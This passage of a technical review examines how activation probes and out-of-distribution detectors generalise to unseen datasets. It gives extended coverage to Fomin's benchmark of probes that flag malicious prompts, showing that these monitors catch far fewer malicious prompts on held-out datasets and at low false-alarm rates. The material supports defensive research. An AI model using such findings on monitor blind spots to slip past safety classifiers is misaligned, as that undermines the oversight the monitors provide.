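The similarity of the tasks explains a large part of the disagreement. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) used the same Qwen model as Bhatnagar and colleagues. Its linear probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions, but poorly between those and questions about biology or mathematics. Probes can transfer between sets of mathematics problems, however. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, worked almost as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself.

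Similarity between tasks depends on more than subject matter. Probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86 on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", but were near chance on GSM8K. Both tasks involve arithmetic, but GSM8K's word problems take several steps, and the probes had to predict whether the model would answer correctly before it had begun those steps.

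Azizian and colleagues examined whether the directions their probes had learned could explain how well the probes transferred. Probes with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation. They describe most pairs as nearly orthogonal, but they apply this label to any pair with a cosine below 0.5. Two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so some of these probes may still have a good deal in common.

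Training on more tasks didn't solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, AUROC dropped substantially on every task, and no weighted sum of the six separate directions matched a probe trained on the seventh. Bhatnagar and colleagues got strong results by training on all their datasets together, which included the one they tested on.

A cautious threshold can reduce the share of wrong answers accepted, but it also rejects many correct ones. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. Probes with an ordinary threshold accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A method designed for several tasks reduced the average to 9%, but accepted only 24% of correct answers. If half of the model's answers were right, such a system would answer about one question in six.

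Vaddi and Vaddi's probes sometimes did far worse than chance. A probe trained on one model's errors in finding code vulnerabilities had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as a sign that the same neurons accompany errors in one domain and correct answers in another. But the probe may simply have learned to detect safe code. If a model calls almost every program vulnerable, its errors will be mostly on safe programs, so a probe trained to detect those errors will mostly detect safe code, and its scores could point in any direction on moral questions. This probe also barely worked on code (0.563), and some of the test sets were very small, with as few as 26 examples.

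### Layers, labels and features

These studies differ in more than task similarity. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes, varying the probe design and the size of the shift. They measured the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers by quality and 0 for a random one. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on three short-answer datasets. The last column is an untrained baseline, the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer.

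| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, including some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The choice of layer makes a modest difference on familiar data but a large one after a shift. Averaging over the tokens of an answer also transferred better than using a single token. Bhatnagar and colleagues used a middle layer and a probe that reads every token, which were the better choices, whereas Azizian and colleagues' main results use the last layer and the final token. These choices can't fully explain the difference between the two papers' findings, because Azizian and colleagues got similar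 results when they used a layer three-quarters of the way through the model.

The more serious problem for these probes is that, on short answers, they rarely beat the baseline of answer probability. Stacey and colleagues tested 11 trained methods on short answers, and only one beat this baseline under any shift. It did so on one of two models, by 0.02, and the method itself included the answer probability. On long answers the baseline was no better than chance, but the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on the dataset it was trained on and only 0.03 when trained on other datasets.

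The apparent loss also depends on how researchers label answers. The figures in the table use labels from a small model that scores whether an answer agrees with the reference. With those labels, the middle-layer probe kept 51% of its original score under the largest shift, but it kept 66% when a large language model judged the short answers instead. Labelling doesn't explain why Bhatnagar and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues disagree, since both used a language model as judge. Ha and Vo labelled answers by word overlap, which may have contributed to their low scores.

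A probe can also do well on its own dataset without learning anything about the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that error rates often vary by subject, so a probe can succeed by learning which subjects are hard. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier that saw only another model's embedding of the question had an AUROC of 0.852 on trivia, higher than the 0.804 of the probe on Llama's own activations. On other facts and simple sums, the classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.66, while the probe's stayed between 0.68 and 0.86. The activations therefore contain some information about the model's own knowledge that carries over to other datasets, but a test on the training dataset can't reveal it.

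Simpler inputs often transfer better to new datasets. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of features on seven datasets. Within a dataset, raw activations and attention patterns were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough for useful detection. Across datasets, their advantage shrank, and several compact features, such as the model's ten highest output probabilities, transferred better. Larger probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

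Ha and Vo added four numbers to the 4,096 activations in their probe's input: the average and maximum negative log probability, and the average and maximum entropy, over the answer's tokens. This raised the cross-dataset AUROC in all 18 of their short-answer tests. With Llama 2, for example, a probe trained on SQuAD improved from 0.67 to 0.78 on TriviaQA. In multiple-choice tests with the same model, similar additions lowered the AUROC in four of nine cases, all of which were already close to chance. The added numbers are much like the answer probabilities that Kamath and colleagues used in their calibrator, which did not use the model's activations.

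## Tests on datasets the detector has not seen

Probes for factual errors often do well on the dataset they were trained on and much worse on others. Outlier detectors can have the same weakness, and whether an experiment reveals it depends on how the experimenter splits the data into training and test sets.

### Four ways to divide the data

The easiest test is a random split, in which the experimenter shuffles all the labelled texts, trains the detector on most of them and tests it on the rest. A harder test holds out a whole class of outliers, such as every request about travel. A held-out-dataset test is stricter still, because the test outliers come from a dataset not used in training. The experimenter can also tune the detector on another separate dataset, so that no setting or threshold depends on the source of the test outliers.

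| Design | New in the test | Still shared with training or tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual texts | Categories, format, method of collection |
| Held-out outlier class | Categories | Format, method of collection |
| Held-out dataset | Format and method of collection, usually categories too | Any settings chosen on the test data |
| Separate datasets for training, tuning and testing | All of the above | Whatever all the datasets have in common |

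Suppose a bank collects 5,000 requests typed into its app and, as outliers, 5,000 posts from an internet forum. The requests all start with a lower-case letter, and the posts all start with a capital. A classifier that checks only the first letter would label every text in a random test split correctly. In use, it would accept "write me a sonnet" and flag "Please transfer fifty dollars" from a customer whose phone adds capitals. The capital letter is a shortcut feature, meaning that it separates the two training datasets but is unrelated to whether the bank can handle a request. A larger random split wouldn't expose the problem, because the added test texts would have the same pattern of capitals.

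Combining many datasets doesn't necessarily help. A benchmark might contain ten datasets, five with only normal texts and five with only outliers. A classifier that correctly identifies a text's dataset 97% of the time will get at least 97% of the labels right, even if it has learned nothing general about what makes a text an outlier. On an eleventh dataset, it can only label texts by which of the ten datasets they resemble.

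Topic can be a shortcut too. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) is about probes that predict a language learner's level from an essay. Exams tell learners what to write about, so topic and level are correlated within a corpus, and a probe can predict level from topic. The experimenters therefore withheld one whole corpus at a time. A probe can still learn the topics in the other corpora, but it scores lower on the withheld one if it relies on them.

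Experimenters can also remove a shortcut before training. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a character-level language model, they converted the Wikipedia text to lower case and deleted every character that didn't occur in the ID corpus, because a single unusual character could otherwise have identified a text as an outlier. They found that making the auxiliary text more like the ID text in this way significantly improved detection in their language experiments. They warn that without this step, a network can find "easy-to-learn cues" and become a weaker detector.

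### A third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how much a test with only two datasets overstates performance. Their experiments use images, and no equivalent exists for text. The procedure, which they call OD-test, works as follows:

1. Choose one dataset as ID and train the underlying model on part of it, for example as an image classifier.
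2. Use more ID images and one outlier dataset to fit the detector. For a simple score such as maximum softmax probability, this only means choosing a threshold.
3. Measure the detector's accuracy on new ID images and a different outlier dataset, giving the two groups equal weight.
4. Repeat with every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

A binary classifier trained to separate ID images from outliers was almost perfect when the test outliers came from the same dataset as the training outliers, averaged over 46 pairs of datasets. When the test outliers came from a third dataset, its accuracy fell to 68%, averaged over 308 combinations, compared with 50% for guessing. If the classifier still accepted nearly all new ID images, as its results on pairs suggest, then it detected only about 36% of the new outliers.

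Performance was most overstated for detectors with more freedom to adapt to the training outliers. A deep network can adjust millions of weights to separate two particular datasets, while a softmax score has only one threshold to adjust. But even the best method under OD-test, an adjusted softmax score called ODIN, averaged less than 80%. This may be partly because its threshold was chosen on one set of outliers and was wrong for another, an error that does not affect AUROC.

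The 68% figure is weak evidence of how a modern text detector would perform, because each classifier trained on one narrow outlier dataset, as in the earlier one-dimensional example where the detector learned to flag only large values. Shafaei and colleagues recommend using the widest variety of training outliers available. Their result does show that a detector can be nearly perfect on a pair of datasets and still miss most outliers from a third.

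Hendrycks and colleagues trained on one source of outliers, chose the weight λ using a second, and tested on others. They used the same λ for all of their text experiments, whereas some earlier methods had tuned their settings separately for each source of test outliers.

### Strict tests of text detectors

Several experiments described earlier test text detectors on outliers from new datasets, but they cover few sources of training outliers. Four studies of outlier exposure and related methods, including one by Yao and colleagues, took their training outliers from the same Wikipedia corpus, WikiText-2. Studies by Ren and colleagues and by Hofmann and colleagues used web text from C4 and ParaCrawl. Yao and colleagues used SST film-review sentences as ID data and tested on four of the sources that Hendrycks and colleagues had used. They confirmed that training outliers helped, and that mixing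 them to increase their variety helped more.

None of these studies used each dataset in turn for training and for testing, as Shafaei and colleagues did with images. Six outlier datasets would give 30 ordered pairs of training and test sources, enough to show how far a result depends on the choice of source. The closest equivalent on text is the set of 20 pairings that Kamath and colleagues used for question answering, but their detector predicted errors rather than outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues made one substitution, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg. With SST as the ID data, this changed the average AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.901. The result suggests that the choice between broad corpora matters little, though the choice of corpus mattered a great deal for legal text in the translation experiments.

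The ID data in all of these tests also come from a single dataset, split between training and testing. This follows from defining ID by source. An operator who defines ID by an assistant's scope has a harder problem, because the detector must also accept supported requests from a new group of customers or a new version of the app. Tests of OOD detectors rarely include normal inputs from a new source.

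### Malicious and benign prompts from 18 datasets

The most detailed test of detectors that use language-model activations on held-out datasets is for distinguishing malicious prompts from benign ones. This is not strictly OOD detection, because a malicious prompt can be familiar to the model. In both tasks, though, the developer has to use a collection of labelled datasets, each with its own format, to represent everything the detector will meet.

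Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some datasets contain only malicious prompts, some only benign ones, and the rest both. The main detector is a linear probe, a logistic regression on the model's activations at the last token of the user's message. Fomin first evaluated it with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn. He then merged the smallest dataset with a closely related one, leaving 17, and trained 17 probes, each on 16 datasets and tested on the one left out. The table gives AUROCs, with malicious prompts as the positive class.

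| Model | Cross-validation | Held-out datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the share of pairs in which a benign prompt scores above a malicious one rises from 0.4% to 8.8% on datasets the detector has not seen. The usual check on a held-out test set didn't reveal this, because the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. The AUROC on the official test splits of six datasets was 0.997.

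The averages combine very different results for individual datasets. With Llama, accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 points lower on the held-out test than on a dataset's official test split. On the Enron corpus of office emails, all of them benign, a probe trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8%, while one that had never seen any Enron emails flagged 17.4%. Results also varied unpredictably between models. The probe caught 98.9% of the prompts in one malicious dataset using Llama's activations, but none using those of the smaller Qwen model.

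Single-label datasets make shortcuts especially easy, but they don't account for the whole gap. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mixture of malicious and benign prompts.

Fomin's AUROC calculation could exaggerate the gap. AUROC can't be calculated for a dataset with only one label, so he pools the scores of all 17 probes. If one probe's scores are generally higher than another's, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. This probably affected a small neural network he also tested, whose pooled AUROC was only 0.841 although its accuracy was within two points of the linear probe's.

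A follow-up study, *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), extended the benchmark to 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, and calculated a separate AUROC for each of the seven datasets with both labels. For the linear probe, the average of these was 0.814 and the pooled value was 0.796. Pooling made little difference, so the loss in ranking is real, at least for linear probes on these datasets. For a small neural network, the average was 0.844 and the pooled value was 0.747. The two studies share an author and many datasets, so the second isn't an independent replication.

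David and colleagues compared five probe designs, including some that read every token of the prompt. Each design had an AUROC of about 0.998 in cross-validation but averaged between 0.81 and 0.92 on the seven held-out datasets. Performance varied more between held-out datasets than between probe designs. One benign dataset consists of multi-turn conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, and all five designs flagged more than 97% of its texts as malicious. Many of the benchmark's other conversations with tools are malicious, so the probes may have learned to associate the format with malicious text.

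### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin trained a second set of probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and the hope is that each will have a recognisable meaning. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, with an average of 47 active for each token.

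Let wⱼ be the probe's coefficient for feature j when it trains on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ the coefficient when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = min over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Suppose a coefficient is 2.0 with all the data, and 1.9, 1.7 and 0.2 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. The ratios are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.1. The retention is the smallest ratio, 0.1, and most of the feature's weight comes from the third dataset. A negative retention means that leaving out a dataset reverses the sign of the coefficient.

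Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) are shortcuts for Llama, compared with 44% for Gemma. Llama's share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts are active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones. The other six are active at least one and a half times as often on malicious prompts, so they look like useful signs of malice until a particular dataset is removed. One of these six then keeps only 3% of its coefficient.

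Low retention shows that a feature depends on a particular dataset, but the feature isn't necessarily spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of malicious prompt, a feature that correctly identifies that kind will lose its coefficient when the dataset is left out. Still, the features with high retention separated malicious from benign prompts better on several other measures, which suggests that the retention score is informative.

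### Dataset identity in the activations

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% of the time using the activations in Llama's last layer, compared with about 6% for guessing. A probe could therefore easily use a prompt's source as a clue. The classifier's accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe does this, since datasets as different as office emails and programming exercises should be easy to tell apart.

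A more direct experiment removes the information. The weights of the dataset classifier define the directions in which the datasets differ most. Fomin took the 16 most important, wrote them as the columns of a matrix V of perpendicular unit vectors, and replaced each activation vector h with

h′ = h − V Vᵀ h

This sets the components of h along those 16 directions to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training the probe on h′ lowered its accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, whereas accuracy should have risen if relying on those directions only hurt generalization. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the drop wasn't simply due to losing 16 of 4,096 dimensions.

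Accuracy changed much more on some individual datasets than it did on average, rising by 21.4 points on one malicious dataset and falling by 34.4 on another. The original probe's weight vector had 9.2% of its squared length within the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify malice. Removing the dataset-identifying directions therefore also removes some information about malice.

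### Seven attempts to close the gap

Removing the dataset directions was one of seven remedies that Fomin tried. Another, domain-adversarial training, trains the detector together with a classifier that predicts which dataset an example came from, and rewards internal representations on which that classifier fails. Three others change how much each training example counts. The original Llama probe was 81.8% accurate on held-out datasets, and the table shows how much each remedy changed accuracy. All of the experiments except the last use Llama.

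| Remedy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 points |
| Removing 16 dataset directions | −1.75 points |
| Weighting examples by 1 / size of their dataset | −1.0 points |
| Weighting examples by 1 / square root of that size | −0.5 points |
| Giving each category of malicious prompt equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Balancing malicious and benign examples | 0.0 or −0.1 points, depending on the version |
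| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 points |

None of these comes close to restoring cross-validation performance. Domain-adversarial training was also unstable, raising accuracy by 13 points on one dataset and lowering it by 9 on another. Fomin didn't search the settings exhaustively and doesn't rule out better ones.

When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe, its average AUROC on held-out datasets only fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carry much the same information, so the probe can use them instead. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and treats the retention score as a way to diagnose a probe rather than an explanation of its errors.

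Missing coverage is another plausible cause. A held-out dataset may contain kinds of malicious or benign prompt that no other dataset has, and even a probe that had learned no shortcuts would fail on these. One of Fomin's comparisons supports this. Two of the malicious datasets consist of plainly harmful requests. When he held them out one at a time, so that each probe could train on the other, the probes caught 71.1% of these requests. When he held out both, the probes caught 44.6%. Training on the other dataset evidently helps a great deal, either because its requests are similar in substance or because they are similar in form. Rewriting all of the datasets in one format and repeating the test would help separate the two explanations.

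### Thresholds on new datasets

A detector in use needs a threshold as well as a good ranking. For each dataset with both malicious and benign prompts, Fomin held the dataset out of training and found the threshold that gave the best F1 score on it. These thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Converted to odds, the highest threshold is about 270 times the lowest.

Part of this spread is expected, because the best threshold depends on how common malicious prompts are. They make up 95% of one dataset with a best threshold of 0.01. But they make up 37% of another dataset with the same best threshold and 50% of the dataset with a best threshold of 0.73, and that difference is too small to explain such different thresholds. Using the usual threshold of 0.5 instead of the best one lowers the F1 score by 17 points on one dataset and by less than one point on two others.

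Despite an AUROC of 0.912, the held-out probes missed many malicious prompts at low false-alarm rates. When Fomin set the threshold so that the probes flagged 3.0% of prompts from the benign datasets, they caught between 54% and 88% of malicious prompts, depending on the category. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which would still mean 400 false alarms in every 100,000 benign prompts, they caught between 12% and 46%.

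Resetting the threshold for each new dataset wouldn't be enough either. David and colleagues did this for their linear probe, setting the threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in each dataset that contained both benign and malicious ones. The probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in cross-validation but an average of only 38.9% on held-out datasets. It also ranked malicious prompts above benign ones less reliably on the held-out datasets, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

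Detectors of AI-written text show the same pattern. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa to distinguish human from machine writing on MAGE, a collection covering ten domains such as news, product reviews and stories, leaving out one domain at a time. They also trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another. The last column below is the share of machine-written texts the detector catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of the human texts in the test set.

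| Training data | Test data | AUROC | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | MAGE, same domains | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| MAGE, nine domains | MAGE, tenth domain (average) | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| FAID (academic writing) | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 0.949 | 83.2% |
| MIRAGE (five domains) | FAID (academic writing) | 0.920 | 4.2% |

The last two rows have similar AUROCs, but one detector catches most machine-written texts and the other almost none. This can happen if, for example, 8% of human texts score above every machine text and the other 92% score below every machine text. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 1% of human texts has to lie among the highest-scoring 8%, above every machine text, so it catches none of them.

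The figures in the last column also assume that someone has set the threshold using labelled human texts from the new domain. Without this step, the results are much worse. On the held-out MAGE domains, the detector gave 60.4% of human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written, so a cut-off of 0.95 would have misclassified most of them. The AUROC could still be high, because a human text that scores 0.96 is ranked correctly if the machine texts score 0.99.

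Shen and colleagues found that training on several benchmarks together helped, but the detector still performed far worse on a new benchmark than on familiar data. Adapting it with ten labelled human texts and ten labelled machine texts from the new domain partly closed this gap. The adapted detector, combined with the original, caught 69.0% of machine texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, up from 58.8%. Using up to 50 examples of each kind made essentially no further difference.

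OOD detectors in the strict sense have one advantage here, because their thresholds usually depend only on ID texts. As long as the ID data stay the same, new kinds of outlier can change the share of outliers caught, but the false-alarm rate stays at the chosen 5%. In the tests by Fomin and by Shen and colleagues, the normal texts also came from new sources, so the false-alarm rate changed too. An OOD detector loses this advantage when the ID texts change, for example when customers start to phrase supported requests differently.

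Thresholds can carry over between datasets that are similar enough. *Knowing When to Quit* moved a probe between two sets of mathematics problems without changing its threshold, and the probe still beat every baseline in both directions.

### What a new dataset can miss

A detector that passes a test on a held-out dataset may still rely on shortcuts, because the new dataset may contain the same ones. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that training and test datasets for question-answering models share many of their shortcuts. The test datasets also differed greatly in how well they exposed a model's reliance on shortcuts. The TREC experiments described earlier carry the same risk. Their ID texts are all questions, so testing on another source of statements would not show whether the detector does more than tell questions from statements.

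Datasets can also overlap directly. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in his benchmark were exact duplicates of prompts in another dataset, all of them benign. A probe tested on a held-out benign dataset had therefore already been trained on some of its prompts, which slightly inflates the held-out results. For three of the four models, he also chose the layer that did best on the held-out datasets, which has a similar effect.

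The choice of datasets affects how well such a test predicts performance in use. If they all come from similar sources, the test will understate how poorly the detector generalizes. If they are unlike the operator's traffic, the test could understate or overstate it. Fomin recommends choosing datasets that differ in format as well as content, and training a classifier to check how easily the datasets can be told apart. The test also requires a new training run for each dataset, which takes minutes for a linear probe but could be too expensive for a large fine-tuned model.

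## Shifts that trained detectors miss, and harm to normal inputs

A trained detector can fail on a new dataset for three reasons. The new outliers may be unlike the ones it trained on, their embeddings may overlap with those of in-distribution data, or the "outliers" may be normal inputs that the model could have handled despite their unfamiliar style. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, has evidence on all three, but most of its experiments use images.

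### Outliers unlike the training outliers

To test the extra-class design, Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on two classes of CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the OOD class. They then tested it on the other 96 classes. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

The density ratio explains this. A hamster looks far more like a porcupine than like a cup or a skyscraper, so the classifier treats it as ID, much as the narrow detector in the one-dimensional example accepted values around −4. The classifier never had to learn a feature that separates porcupines from other small animals. Few developers would use only two kinds of outlier, but a banking assistant whose training outliers are all about sport and the weather has the same problem when a customer asks about another bank's mortgage.

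The closest recent experiments on text are about detecting unanswerable questions, which is related to OOD detection but differs from it because an unanswerable question doesn't have to come from a new source. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of six current language models. A question can be unanswerable because a maths problem leaves out a quantity, because a passage doesn't contain the answer, or because nobody knows the answer. Probes transferred between two sets of maths problems with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97, and between two sets of questions about passages with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?", had an AUROC of about 0.995 on their own dataset but only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets.

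Wording is part of the reason. The answerable questions in that dataset come from trivia collections and the unanswerable ones don't, so a classifier that only counts words reaches an AUROC of 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations predictable from word counts, the AUROC on the maths set rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 for three models but stayed between 0.53 and 0.63 for the other three. They leave open whether the models represent the two kinds of unanswerable question differently.

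Changing the format can hurt a probe's performance even more than changing the subject. In another test, a user supplied the details of a task one message at a time, and the probe had to detect when the assistant had enough information to answer. At the middle and late layers of three of the four models tested, probes trained on single questions had AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.55, so some ranked conversations almost backwards. An assistant that relied on these probes would have stopped asking questions one or two messages too early in 74–98% of conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

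A less flexible detector may lose less performance on new datasets. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) compares a trained classifier with a method that scores questions along a single direction in the model's activations. The classifier was slightly better on the dataset it was trained on, but its performance dropped by an average of 30.2% on other datasets, compared with 7.4% for the single direction.

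### Outliers whose embeddings overlap with ID data

If a network gives a cat and a dog the same embedding, every detector that reads only that embedding must give them the same score, however many labelled dogs the detector has trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues found nearly this problem in an image classifier for aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which can tell those classes apart without any feature that separates cats from dogs. The embeddings of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs.

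To estimate how much of the error any detector could avoid, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of ID images and the true outliers, then tested it on new images from both sources. No deployed detector would have the true outliers to train on, so they treat the classifier's AUROC as an upper bound and the remaining error as irreducible. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the ID data and photos from other classes as the outliers, this error was still over 5% for the largest model they tried, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

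The bound applies only to linear classifiers that read one vector from one layer, so "irreducible" is too strong. A non-linear classifier, or one that reads other layers, could do better. A text classifier could also use individual tokens to separate groups whose averages are identical, as AP-OOD does in its toy case.

The embeddings usually contain some of the difference, but the detector gives it too little weight. Li, Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which embeddings vary most, and kept only the number of directions that worked best for each set of outliers. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best choice for one set didn't transfer to others. Keeping only 32 directions helped one model detect the photos from other classes, but made it worse at detecting textures and photos of plants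 and animals. Discarding a direction that contains only noise for one set of outliers helps to detect that set, but makes another set harder to detect if the direction separates it from the ID data.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in text. The ID data were posts from 20 Newsgroups, and the outliers were posts about Mac hardware, which were not used to fine-tune the RoBERTa classifier. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the outliers reached an AUROC of 0.91, so the embeddings contained most of the information needed to detect them. The better of two ID-only distance scores reached only 0.57 on the same embeddings.

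The mathematics is simple if the outliers differ from the ID data only in their mean. Let Δ be the difference between the two means and Σ the covariance they share. Balachandran shows that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance then depends on the shift only through

Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

which measures its size relative to the spread of the ID data. The direction of the shift makes no difference, because the detector has never seen an outlier. A linear classifier learns the direction from labelled outliers and can ignore the noise in all the others.

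A detector trained on labels can learn to pick out almost any group, familiar or not, so a high upper bound doesn't show that the outliers are unfamiliar to the model. In an experiment on scanned documents, Balachandran examined a test that counted memos as outliers although the model had trained on memos. A linear classifier separated the memos from the other documents perfectly, while the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.555. When the model was retrained without memos, the distance's AUROC rose to 0.937.

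For intent classifiers, the hardest outliers are unsupported requests on a supported subject. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on ten examples of each of 50 banking intents, with no outliers. They tested it on off-topic requests and on requests with 27 held-out banking intents, choosing a separate confidence threshold for each kind of outlier using validation examples of that kind. The system rejected 94.0% of the off-topic requests but only 79.1% of the requests with held-out intents. It also labelled 59.7% of supported requests correctly with the threshold for held-out intents, compared with 70.3% with the threshold for off-topic requests, partly because the stricter threshold for held-out intents rejected more supported requests.

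Shared words were not the only cause. In a smaller banking test, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues blanked out the five words that each pair of easily confused intents most often had in common, and the classifier still confused most of the pairs. One request was for the due date of a water bill. With "bill", "pay" and three other words blanked out, the classifier chose the intent for checking a bill's balance, with a confidence of 0.84. These tests use ID-only scores, so they show how hard such outliers are to detect, but not how much labelled outliers would help.

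### Normal inputs in an unfamiliar style

A detector trained on outliers uses whatever separates them from the in-distribution data. If the outliers differ in style as well as subject, as web text does from banking requests, the detector may flag a supported request because the customer wrote it as a formal letter. Adding more outliers from the same web crawl would reinforce this reliance on style, because style predicts the label in the training data.

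*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that image detectors meant to find new categories rely heavily on background shift, so they easily mistake familiar categories in a new style for outliers. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), none of the seven detectors compared could reject a large share of images from new categories without also rejecting many background-shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

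The clearest example in text is a detector of machine writing trained by Shen and colleagues, which gave most human texts from unfamiliar domains a very high probability of being machine-written. Sending uncertain cases to a person would have caught few of these errors, because 99.4% of the 10,000 texts from those domains, human and machine, had a probability either below 0.05 or above 0.95. Text experiments on OOD detection seldom measure how many normal inputs from new sources are wrongly flagged, so it's unclear how often trained OOD detectors make the same mistake.

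Researchers also disagree on whether missing background shift is a mistake. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, tested eight ID-only methods and counted undetected background shift as a weakness. By that standard, a detector should have flagged the Yelp reviews, even though Arora and colleagues' film-review classifier handled them slightly better than film reviews. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines the detector's task more usefully for an operator, as finding inputs to which the model cannot, or is not meant to, generalise.

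That definition still covers some background shifts. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a paper on images, argues that a change of style or quality can make a task impossible even though the set of labels stays the same. A text equivalent would be a review so garbled that nobody could tell whether it is positive. There is no natural dividing line between that and a harmless change of vocabulary, so the operator has to measure how well the model does on the shifted inputs.

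### Lower accuracy after outlier exposure

Outlier exposure can also make the task model less accurate on normal inputs that aren't rejected. Li, Lu and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. They tested the classifiers on photos of the same categories from two other collections, and on CIFAR-10 photos with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% on these shifted inputs. It improved detection of most new categories, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photos used as training outliers.

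In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured the same trade-off on photos with added random noise. The last column of the table is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. DUL is their method.

| ID data | Training | Accuracy, normal photos | Accuracy, noisy photos | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No outliers | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
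| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy with margins | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | No outliers | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Outlier exposure | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
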